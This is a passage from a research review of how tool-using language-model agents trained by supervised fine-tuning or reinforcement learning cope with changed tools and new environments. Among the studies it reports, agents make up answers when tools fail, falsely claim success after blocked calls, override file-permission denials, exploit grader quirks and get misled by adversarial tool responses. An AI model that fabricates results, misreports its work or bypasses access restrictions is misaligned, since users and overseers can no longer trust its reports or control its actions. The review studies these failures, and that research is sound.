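| Change to the tools | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name replaced by a synonym | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
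| Small addition to the name | 29.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% |
| Name replaced by a random code | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| New rule for calculating prices | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Familiar name, forbidding description | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Order of dependencies reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Even changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the SFT agent's score to 66.9%, while the RL agent's stayed at 90.9%. But neither agent had trouble when the keyword that introduces a tool's inputs changed from "args" to "arguments".

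Under the new pricing rule, the tools kept their names, but their descriptions gave a different discount. One tool returned a discounted adult price of 18.8, which its description defined as 0.1 times the full price. The SFT agent repeated the new rule correctly, then answered 94.0, with the correct 188 in brackets. The 94.0 comes from dividing 18.8 by 0.2, the old factor for child tickets.

The forbidding description was a harder test. A tool kept its familiar name, but its new description restricted it to a useless purpose, such as returning the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. A new tool did the original job. Both agents lost many points, and they lost even more when two lookups had to be done in the reverse order. For example, if the training tools went from name to coordinates to phone number, the new ones might go from name to phone number to coordinates. Both agents often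 followed the old order even though the descriptions gave the new one.

### Do the explanations fit the results?

Lv and colleagues attribute the SFT agent's losses to "symbolic anchoring", in which the agent relies on a tool's exact name instead of its description. The test in which a tool's description forbade its use supports this. The SFT agent called the forbidden tool at an average rate of 17.7%, compared with 3.7% for the untrained model, so SFT seems to have caused most of this reliance on names.

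*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) found the same habit in another environment, WebShop, after renaming the "click" action to "press". Agents trained on recorded rollouts kept trying to click, although "click" was no longer valid and the environment listed "press" as a valid action. Untrained agents almost never did this. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) also cites several studies in which renaming tools or their inputs lowered accuracy, and others in which the order of equivalent tools affected which one the agent chose.

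Lv and colleagues attribute the RL agent's better results to its interaction with the tools, which penalised it for ignoring what they returned. However, its rate of calls to the forbidden tool was 3.8%, almost the same as the untrained model's, so RL may only have preserved an ability that SFT damaged. SFT used a learning rate 30 times higher, and Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments showed how much forgetting can depend on the learning rate. The test with random codes is better evidence that RL taught the agent something, because the RL agent kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with 76% for the untrained model and 79% for the SFT agent.

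Some results don't fit the explanation. Lv and colleagues claim that SFT's dependence on names grows as training continues, but under forbidding descriptions the SFT agent kept 53% of its accuracy at step 200 and 61% at step 800. The RL agent kept 89% after 40 steps and only 75% after 280. When the coordinate lookup had the forbidding description, the RL agent almost never called it and still lost 18 points, so it must have failed for some other reason.

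The RL agent was also less robust than the SFT agent when the users' requests changed. Adding irrelevant small talk lowered the RL agent's score to 61.0%, while the SFT agent still scored 75.2%. These results make it hard to conclude that training an agent on its own rollouts makes it more adaptable in general.

### Answers to impossible tasks

In another test, a necessary tool failed and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to report that the task was impossible. The untrained model did so 12.2% of the time and the SFT agent only 0.2%. In one rollout, the distance calculator returned a message that it was unavailable, but the SFT agent claimed to have calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

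The RL agent also refused too rarely. Lv and colleagues report that it usually recognised that the tool had failed but often made up an answer anyway. It once wrote that the tool was unavailable, proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and gave that figure as its answer. In another rollout with the same error, it correctly refused. Lv and colleagues call this "boundary blindness" and attribute it to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution.

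The reward formula makes this plausible. Suppose a refusal in the correct format earns the full format score of 0.2. A guess in the same format earns 0.2 + 0.8p on average, where p is the probability that it is right. Since p can't be negative, refusing never earns more than guessing.

But the SFT agent also made up answers, and it had no reward to maximize. A simpler explanation for both agents is that neither had seen a training task where refusing was correct. The RL agent's experience with error codes could explain why they failed differently. Separating these explanations would require training an RL agent on some impossible tasks and rewarding it for refusing them.

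### Adding altered responses to the training data

Lv and colleagues' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT), is a form of SFT. By default, 30% of the training data consists of altered rollouts, which come in three types:

- In the first type, an unexpected observation interrupts a successful rollout, and the agent learns the action that gets the task back on track.
- The second type contains an error that nobody could work around, followed by a refusal.
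- The third type has reworded tool names and descriptions.

Lv and colleagues also trained agents on each type separately. The first two columns below show how much accuracy fell relative to the closed environment, and the last shows the share of impossible tasks the agent refused.

| Training data | Loss with forbidding description | Loss with instruction to use another tool | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
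| Successful rollouts only | 50.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| With unexpected observations | 30.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| With fatal errors | 38.9% | 36.5% | 99.2% |
| With reworded tools | 14.9% | 34.2% | 2.1% |
| With all three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 99.6% |

PAFT also reduced the loss on a reasoning test from 28.0% to 9.8%. Lv and colleagues label this test as the one with reversed dependencies, but the 28.0% matches their result for the medical domain, so it's unclear which test this was.

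PAFT uses no on-policy sampling, yet it did better than RL on the test with forbidding descriptions. The 50.4% loss without PAFT matches the result for the adult-price tool, where the RL agent lost 29.6%. In this case, choosing useful observations for the training data helped more than having the agent produce its own rollouts in an unchanged environment.

The gains were also specific to the kind of practice. Unexpected observations taught the agent to follow an instruction to use another tool but not to refuse an impossible task, while fatal errors taught it to refuse but not to switch tools. Lv and colleagues generated the altered rollouts without using the exact variations in the test, but instructions to switch tools appeared in both. Their results therefore show that an agent can learn to handle new examples of a familiar problem. They are weaker evidence about kinds of problems absent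 from training, although practice with reworded tools helped considerably with forbidding descriptions.

### Larger models and plausible errors

OpenAgent tested one small model on narrow, synthetic tasks with a simple reward. Lv and colleagues partly addressed these limitations by replacing the distance calculator with a live driving-distance service and retraining both agents. The main patterns were the same, so they don't depend on made-up tool responses, but they could still depend on the model or the reward.

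Studies of larger models have found similar failures, but they did not control the models' training. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. The faults included outdated documentation, lost inputs, timeouts, changed output and conflicting sources. Every task still had at least one route to the right answer. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

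As in OpenAgent, changes to the form of a tool's output were relatively easy to handle. The models solved 58% of tasks with such changes on average, compared with about 26% when the fault dropped or altered the inputs to a call. The tasks differed between faults, which may explain some of this gap.

Tian and colleagues compared five models on 200 of the tasks, with and without the faults. Accuracy was about 35 to 50 points higher without the faults, so the tasks themselves weren't the main obstacle. When a model failed, giving it ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, while giving it a short description of the fault raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5. This suggests that the models could often have recovered but hadn't identified the problem. A deployed agent would rarely get such a description, because someone would first have to know that it had failed and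 why.

An agent that doesn't notice a fault may confidently report a wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents worked with real files and databases, and the researchers injected faults at chosen points. Across 2,100 runs, the share that ended in a wrong or unsupported answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama.

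The most harmful faults produced incomplete but plausible data. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. To check that the content of the response caused such errors, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the response. Agents made up or misreported an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

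A tool's response can do harm even when it looks familiar. An agent can at least tell from an unusual error message that something is wrong, whereas half a sales table looks much like a complete one.

Explicit reasoning seems to help agents catch such problems. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without reasoning first, the share of fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction to report missing data honestly lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but didn't reduce it when the data was partial, presumably because the agents didn't realise anything was missing.

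Instructions can do much more when the failure is obvious. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 reports that six models wrote after a tool call was blocked. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of cases. A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a structured format for reporting evidence reduced it to 0.8%. So at least some of what looks like boundary blindness may be a default that developers can change without retraining the model.

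Recovering from an error isn't always desirable. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as success when the denial is a fault, as it was in their test. If someone had blocked the file on purpose, the same behaviour would bypass a security restriction.

None of these studies of larger models compared the faulty tool responses with those in the models' training environments, so the failures may have causes other than environment shift. The studies also don't establish how the strongest models behave. Kaynar and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade the answers but didn't test it as an agent.

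### Responses chosen by an adversary

A malicious website or tool provider can also deliberately return a response that misleads the agent. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tested this by stopping recorded rollouts partway and inserting hostile text into a tool's response.

If f(o) is the probability that an agent fails after response o, its average failure rate with an ordinary tool is

Σ Env(o | h, a) · f(o),

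where the sum runs over all possible responses. An adversary can instead pick the response with the highest f(o), however rare it would otherwise be. Suppose an agent always fails after one particular response, which an ordinary tool returns once in 10,000 calls. Accidents will cause that failure once in 10,000 calls, but an adversary who discovers the response can send it every time.

A plausible false figure may be enough to mislead the agent, so an adversary doesn't have to send strange text or instructions. If developers train the agent to resist known attacks, the adversary can look for another response that still works. A test with a fixed set of hostile responses can reveal weaknesses, but someone who studies the agent first could make it fail more often than it did in the test.

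## How much of what an agent learns in one environment carries to another?

The tests with altered tools mostly changed one thing at a time, but an agent that moves from a household simulator to an online shop faces new tasks, actions and observations at once. Researchers often write that RL "generalizes" to such changes. This can mean that RL transfers better than SFT, that it transfers well, or that it transfers because the model trains on its own samples, and evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Suppose an untrained agent solves 20% of the tasks in a new environment. An RL agent that solves 22% has transferred better than an SFT agent that solves 5%, but it hasn't transferred well.

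### One training environment, five tests

To measure how well RL transfers, Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, then tested each agent in all five. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and clicks on products. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items as in Minecraft, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid and handles objects, with a list of available actions at every step.

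The table shows how many points each agent gained over the untrained model, in its training environment and on average in the other four:

| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
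| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the gain in the other environments was about 7% of the gain in the training environment for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. Individual results varied widely, and of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell. The 7B model's WebShop score was 28.6 before training, 47.1 after training on SearchQA, and 10.3 after training on BabyAI instead. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since the BabyAI test has only 90 tasks and the TextCraft test 100.

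Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B agent scored 77.5 on hard ones, up from 17.4 and close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. The shop and its actions were the same for both groups, so only the task distribution q had changed. Transfer was weaker on SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the 7B agent's score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 for training on hard questions.

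Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### Which differences between environments matter?

Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to differences in background knowledge, observations and actions. Their clearest example is the gain on WebShop from training on SearchQA, because both environments require searching. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked out the relevant information from the results.

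The paper attributes BabyAI's bad effect to the agent learning to depend on the list of available actions, which WebShop doesn't provide in the same way. But the 3B agent trained with the same list improved on WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation unless the larger model relied on it much more.

Transfer also depends on the test environment. Training elsewhere usually helped in BabyAI and TextCraft, but on average it left SearchQA scores unchanged and slightly lowered ALFWorld scores. Xi and colleagues point to strict checks on actions and sparse feedback as reasons for poor transfer. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action. But they classify TextCraft and ALFWorld identically on all five features they list, including strict checks, sparse rewards and no need for world knowledge. Something else must make TextCraft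 easier to transfer to, possibly its smaller number of action types (3, compared with 13 in ALFWorld).

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared training environments by how well agents trained in them performed in other domains. The best were environments with long observations and complicated plans, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where observations averaged 3,114 characters and plans 44 steps. Realism didn't explain the ranking. ALFWorld came last, but in Xi and colleagues' experiments it was the second-best training environment for the 3B model and the fourth-best for the 7B model. A ranking of training environments may therefore hold only for a particular model and set of tests.

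### Training in a second environment

An agent can also continue its training in the new environment. In 20 experiments, Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another. On average, the second stage lowered its score in the first environment by about 2 points. Its score in the second environment was about 2 points below that of an agent trained only there.

Some pairs of environments did worse. Training on SearchQA lowered an agent's TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6, and an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored only 75.6 in BabyAI, versus 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI. How much BabyAI training lowered the WebShop score also depended on which environment preceded BabyAI. The score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 when BabyAI followed TextCraft, but only from 47.1 to 44.4 when it followed SearchQA.

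Training in all five environments in turn gave roughly the same results as mixing their tasks from the start. This shows that one model can learn all five, but not whether it can handle a new one, because the agents had already trained in every environment used in the test.

### RL compared with SFT

Xi and colleagues didn't train any agents by SFT, so their study can't show whether SFT or RL transfers better. The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images. The model's two tasks were combining the values of four playing cards to reach 24 and following directions through city streets.

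Chu and colleagues trained the model with one set of rules and tested it with another. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Street directions changed from compass points to "left" and "right". They also changed what the model saw by switching from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities. RL and further SFT started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation.

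| Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, in images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows for direction words count single moves, not whole routes. RL did better than SFT in every row, but how well it transferred varied greatly. The gain in new cities was 61 points, while the RL model still failed 85% of the time with new card values in text.

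The SFT scores all fell below the starting point, so SFT damaged abilities the model already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons of this kind measure how well a model retains old abilities, not whether it acquires new ones that transfer. A method can look good on such a test by changing the model less. Retention could account for much of RL's lead over SFT in Chu and colleagues' study, but not for RL's gains over the starting model.

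### Fixed instructions and too few examples

Later work found that SFT's failures depend heavily on the training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban. Their SFT model learned to push a box with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but failed completely when the instructions replaced these with numbers or letters.

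To diagnose the failure, a test version of the game gave the new instructions but accepted only the old commands, and the model solved 93% of its puzzles. The model could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore the instructions, which never changed in training. The SFT agents in Lv and colleagues' experiments similarly relied on familiar tool names.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and explained their meanings in the prompt. Separately, they added written reasoning to the recorded answers. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

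| Training | Familiar commands | New commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed instructions | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT, varied instructions and reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varied instructions solved the problem of new commands but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required examples of reasoning. When training included both, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat RL on nearly every test across two models and two games. RL did better only with a Llama model on a card game with five cards. But Lin and colleagues report only one RL recipe, so the comparison doesn't show how much varied instructions would have helped RL.

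The number of training examples also affects how much carries over. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

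RL, however, had sampled eight answers per question. When Hou and colleagues ran SFT on the same total number of answers, about 138,000, it transferred about as well as RL. Roughly 98,000 of those answers were wrong, and SFT trained the model to reproduce them too. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still helped because many contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rarer solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often, and successfully, in other subjects.

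Part of the measured difference may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7%, while one SFT model scored 1.1%. Since guessing would give about 10%, the SFT model probably failed to answer in the format the test required. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested models on predicting their own behaviour. All three recipes that included SFT ended below the untrained model on unfamiliar tasks, while all three that used only RL ended above it. The paper similarly attributes this to format, saying that SFT tied the model to the format of the recorded answers, so it couldn't produce the formats other tests required.

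*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) is the most direct comparison for tool use, covering models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and several training datasets. SFT was consistently better on tasks like those in training, while GRPO had only a modest advantage on other datasets. This supports the claim that RL transfers better, but the difference is much smaller than in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

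### Do the model's own samples explain the difference?

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL differed from SFT in who wrote the training text, and it also let the model revise its answer after a message from a checking program. With the same amount of computation, allowing up to ten checks in training improved performance with new card values by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when only one was allowed. Practice in using the checker's messages may therefore explain some of the transfer.

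The SFT models that matched or beat RL learned from fixed data, so a model doesn't have to generate its own training samples to transfer well. But much of that data came from other models already trained with RL. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning examples from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on each game. Hou and colleagues' best mixture, which transferred better than RL, took 90% of its answers from an RL-trained version of the student's base model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

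Given that mixture, the on-policy explanation could still be partly right. With one answer per question, data from the RL-trained relative also produced better transfer than data from the larger model alone. Text that resembles what the student would write may be easier to learn from without disturbing other skills, and on-policy sampling produces such text automatically. The two sources could also differ in other ways, such as answer length or the methods they use.

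Hou and colleagues offer a proof that attributes RL's advantage to the reward instead. In their simplified model, each question has K correct methods, but the recorded answers mostly use one. Each test question allows only one method, possibly a rare one. If that method made up no more than 1/K of the recorded answers, the SFT model gives the right answer with a probability of at most one half. The RL model succeeds whichever method is allowed, because its reward counts all correct methods equally. The proof uses the exact average reward, whereas in practice RL relies on sampled answers. A model that never tries a rare method gets no reward for it, so sampling could remove part of RL's advantage.

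A proper test would keep the tasks, the rewards and the update rule the same, change only which model produced the rollouts, and measure performance in an unfamiliar environment. The closest result so far comes from Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments, where student rollouts had an advantage on harder number puzzles, but the advantage didn't always last and the puzzles involved no tools.

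### The same tool in other subjects

What an agent learns may transfer better when its tool stays the same and only the subject changes. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then tested them on three broader benchmarks covering subjects such as physics, biology and business.

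On these benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 53.2%, compared with 38.7% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with the interpreter and 44.7% for one without it. The corresponding figures for the 32B models were 62.0%, 46.6% and 51.8%. The ordinary models did worse with the interpreter than without it, so some of the gain must have come from simply learning to operate the tool. The gain over the ordinary models without the interpreter was 8.5 points at 7B and 10.2 at 32B.

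These gains are larger than most in Xi and colleagues' study, but the environment also changed less between training and testing. The interpreter, the format for calling it and the format for the final answer were the same in every subject. One of the broader benchmarks also included some mathematics. The experiment shows that a model can learn when and how to run a calculation and apply this to chemistry, but it didn't test whether the skill carries over to a different tool.

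### Larger models and more distant environments

More recently trained agents have done better on outside benchmarks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on only 363 tasks led to consistent transfer to five external benchmarks. The paper also argues that success on new tasks from the training environment is weak evidence of transfer, because those tasks share the same tools, templates and grading program, and an agent that has learned to exploit quirks of the grader will do well on them too. It recommends testing with outside tasks and graders, and keeping the results out of every training decision, including when to stop.

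*Rufus-Air* (2026) trained an agent on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments, each with its own database and tools. This raised the agent's score by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and by 9.8 on Tau2-Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop. Both gains are well above the average of about 3 points in Xi and colleagues' study. But the training tools and MCP-Atlas both use the MCP interface, while the actions in ALFWorld and WebShop have little in common.

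Gains from training can also carry over when the program around the model changes. The agent in *ARISE* (2026) trained in one coding program, Kilo Code, and still outperformed the untrained model in another, Terminus-2. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models of three sizes improved on combinations of environments that had never occurred together in training, though each environment had appeared there. The models trained on workflows of at most 14 tool calls and were tested on workflows of up to 28. The 4B and 8B models kept improving on these tests as training progressed, but the 1.7B model got worse on the longer tasks late in training.

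Evidence from wholly unfamiliar environments is more mixed. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved in two domains absent from its training, which it describes only as "a certain degree of cross-domain generalization". *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) measured how transfer changes as tasks become less like those in training, using generated environments with hidden rules that an agent has to discover. The average gain was 0.56 on new tasks from the training families and 0.63 on unfamiliar optimization problems. It fell to 0.24 in environments that required a different kind of decision and to 0.16 in those that limited how much the agent could explore. The agent also gained 2.84 points on an external test of tool use, so some of what it learned carried over to environments with different tasks and interfaces.

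## Can more varied, simulated or continued training close the gap?

Because an agent trained in one environment usually improves much less in others, many developers change what it encounters in training. They add environments, use language models to simulate the tools, or teach the agent to investigate unfamiliar tools. They can also keep training the agent after release, on its users' tasks and tools.

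### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers often handle imperfect simulators with domain randomisation, which means randomly changing the simulator's friction, weights, delays and lighting between rollouts. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to cope with the real machine, which may fall somewhere within their range. For a tool-using agent, the equivalent is varying the tools, the data behind them, the error messages and the program around the model.

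*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) explains why more tasks in a single environment can't replace this. Training in one environment E₀ maximizes V(E₀), the policy's expected reward there. Training across many environments maximizes

J = E[V(E)],  with E ~ p(E),

where p(E) is how often each environment comes up. The best policy for E₀ may rely on something that holds only in E₀, such as a fixed order of tool calls, and extra tasks with the same tools would not expose this.

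The divergence between deployment and training shows how much variety can achieve. Suppose that a fraction w of the training rollouts comes from an environment that behaves exactly like the deployed one, with the same policy and mix of tasks. Every rollout is then at least w times as probable in training as in deployment, so

KL(P_dep ‖ P_train) ≤ log(1/w).

In the earlier timeout example, the divergence was 7.4 nats. If half of the training rollouts had used a tool that times out as often as the deployed one, the divergence would be at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats. But this works only if some training environment can produce the deployed tool's responses. If none ever returns the message about a usage limit, the divergence is infinite, however many environments there are. Developers therefore hope that practice with many tools teaches an agent to read and react to whatever a new one returns,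 though the formula doesn't imply that it will.

### Does transfer grow with the number of environments?

NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model by reinforcement learning with 21 verifiers (the programs that score rollouts) and 37 datasets, producing about 1.2 million rollouts. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training on all 21 environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single one made the model much worse on other benchmarks. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, mixing environments worked about as well as training on them one after another.

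Developers count environments in different ways. NVIDIA's 21 environments cover mathematics, safety and long documents as well as tool use. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an AI agent built 1,827 much smaller environments, each with its own database and tools for a task such as planning a trip.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran the cleanest test of whether the number of training environments matters. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 others. Every model's accuracy on those 50 rose as the training set grew. The smaller sets weren't short of data, because each environment can generate unlimited problems. However, the environments are puzzles, such as sorting numbers or solving a Sudoku, that the model answers without tools. The experiment therefore shows that varied tasks help, but it doesn't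 test whether varied tool responses do.

*Agent-World* (2026) varied the tools by building 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, based on real services and data from the web. It trained Qwen3 models on increasing numbers of these environments. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the gain came from the first 500.

This result is less controlled than it looks. The baseline is the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the gain includes the benefit that any agent training would bring, and the finished model had also learned from a stronger model's rollouts. Half of the average gain came from the web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. On another test, which appears to contain only 21 tasks, the rise from 4.8% to 19.9% amounts to about three more tasks solved.

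*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports that adding environments improved scores. It describes diminishing returns because the gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first gain would have been larger even if every environment had contributed equally.

The kind of environment seems to matter at least as much as the number of environments. In an experiment on an early version of DeepSeek-V3.2, reinforcement learning on the synthetic environments alone substantially improved results on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools had not appeared in training. A related model trained with reinforcement learning only on code and search did not improve on these benchmarks.

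A large number of environments doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 environments and reported strong generalization to three benchmarks. In Agent-World's tests, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.4% on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, compared with 26.2% for Qwen3-8B, but the two models scored almost the same on two broader sets of tool-use tests. Model size may also limit the gains. *EnvScaler* (2026) found that small models were more easily misled by noisy rewards and learned strategies that generalized poorly.

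### Covering the deployed tools

Developers who know where people will use an agent can include those conditions in training. For software tasks, Nemotron 3 Super's developers reproduced the tool formats of Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, inside one training program. They report that this improved the model in all the programs they targeted. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar mix of programs and formats, meant to keep the model from depending on any one of them. In the formula above, this makes w greater than zero for the known programs, but the agent may still have trouble in a program with a different format.

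*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the opposite approach for an agent that answers financial questions. At every stage, from data generation to evaluation, the agent has the same tools for searching company filings, reading documents, retrieving evidence and submitting an answer. This removes tool mismatch if customers also use these tools. But the agent gets no practice with other tools, and an evaluation with identical tools can't measure how much that matters.

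Changing the data behind a tool is easier than changing the tool. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents on questions about a fictional world, then tested them on newly generated worlds, including one ten times larger. Performance held up, so the agents had learned to search, not just memorized the first world's facts. But they searched the same way in every world, which leaves open how they would handle a new search tool.

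Automatic pipelines can also leave out situations an agent needs to practise. DeepSeek kept only synthetic tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter avoids wasting computation on broken tasks, but it also removes every task where the right response is to report that the tools can't do the job. Lv and colleagues' agents rarely refused such tasks until their training data included some.

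### Tools played by a language model

In one of the data pipelines for Nemotron 3 Super, one language model acts as the user, another as the assistant and a third as the tools. When the assistant calls a tool, the third model checks the call for errors and writes a plausible result, so nobody has to build a working service. The pipeline produced 1.5 million rollouts, which NVIDIA used for supervised fine-tuning. These rollouts exposed Nemotron to many more tools, but other models generated the actions.

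Developers can use the simulator to produce rare responses without waiting for a real service to return them. For example, they can instruct it to report a usage limit in one rollout out of ten, or to fail twice and then recover. They still have to think of the failures themselves or ask a model to suggest some, and a language model will tend to suggest failures that people have already written about.

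The simulator's mistakes also become part of the training environment. Suppose an agent books one of three remaining seats and then asks how many are left. A program with a database would return two, but a language model has to infer the answer from the conversation so far and may reply that there are still three. If the model contradicts itself in 1% of calls, about 39% of 50-call rollouts will contain a contradiction, and an agent that trusts its tools will sometimes fail because of the simulator's error. Wang and colleagues wrote their environments as code for this reason, and report that they are more consistent than environments simulated by a language model.

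Reinforcement learning can make some of these mistakes worse by rewarding the agent for exploiting them. If a simulated shop accepts order numbers that don't exist, the agent can learn to invent one instead of looking up the real one. In NVIDIA's pipeline, the model that simulates the tools also receives the user's original request so that its results fit the task, whereas a real search engine receives only the query. An agent trained with such a simulator may not learn to write precise queries or to notice irrelevant results.

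The evidence on whether these errors outweigh the benefits is mixed. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained in fully simulated environments, matched or beat some much larger models on tool-use benchmarks. *Agent-World* reports results for a different 8-billion-parameter model trained with simulated tools. It scored 31.8% on τ²-Bench, above Qwen3-8B's 26.2%, but only 4.1% on a test of tool calls over several turns, where Qwen3-8B scored 35.4%. Such a large drop could come from the model's output format or other parts of its training, so it isn't clear evidence against simulation.

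τ²-Bench is also an imperfect check because a language model plays the user in the test. DeepSeek, for example, used DeepSeek-V3.2 itself in that role. An agent that has learned to satisfy simulated users may do well on this benchmark and worse with people. In the earlier chat experiments, a lenient simulated user harmed document editing.

To limit the damage, ordinary code could track seats and orders, and a language model could write only the unusual messages. The agent would then get varied errors from a tool whose responses don't contradict each other.

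### Learning to predict the next observation

Reinforcement learning for agents usually excludes the tools' text from the loss, so the agent isn't directly trained to predict the results of its actions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, added such training before reinforcement learning. Their main tests were Sokoban, the grid game FrozenLake and Sudoku, whose boards are very unlike ordinary text.

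The model first plays the game, and at each turn it describes the current state, predicts the next one and chooses an action. Software then replaces its descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the model trains on the corrected text by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning follows. Chen and colleagues also added the coordinates of the player and other objects to each board, which makes it easier to read. These are the success rates for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, for a single attempt and for at least one success in eight:

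| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| RL | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| RL with coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| Prediction, then RL with coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

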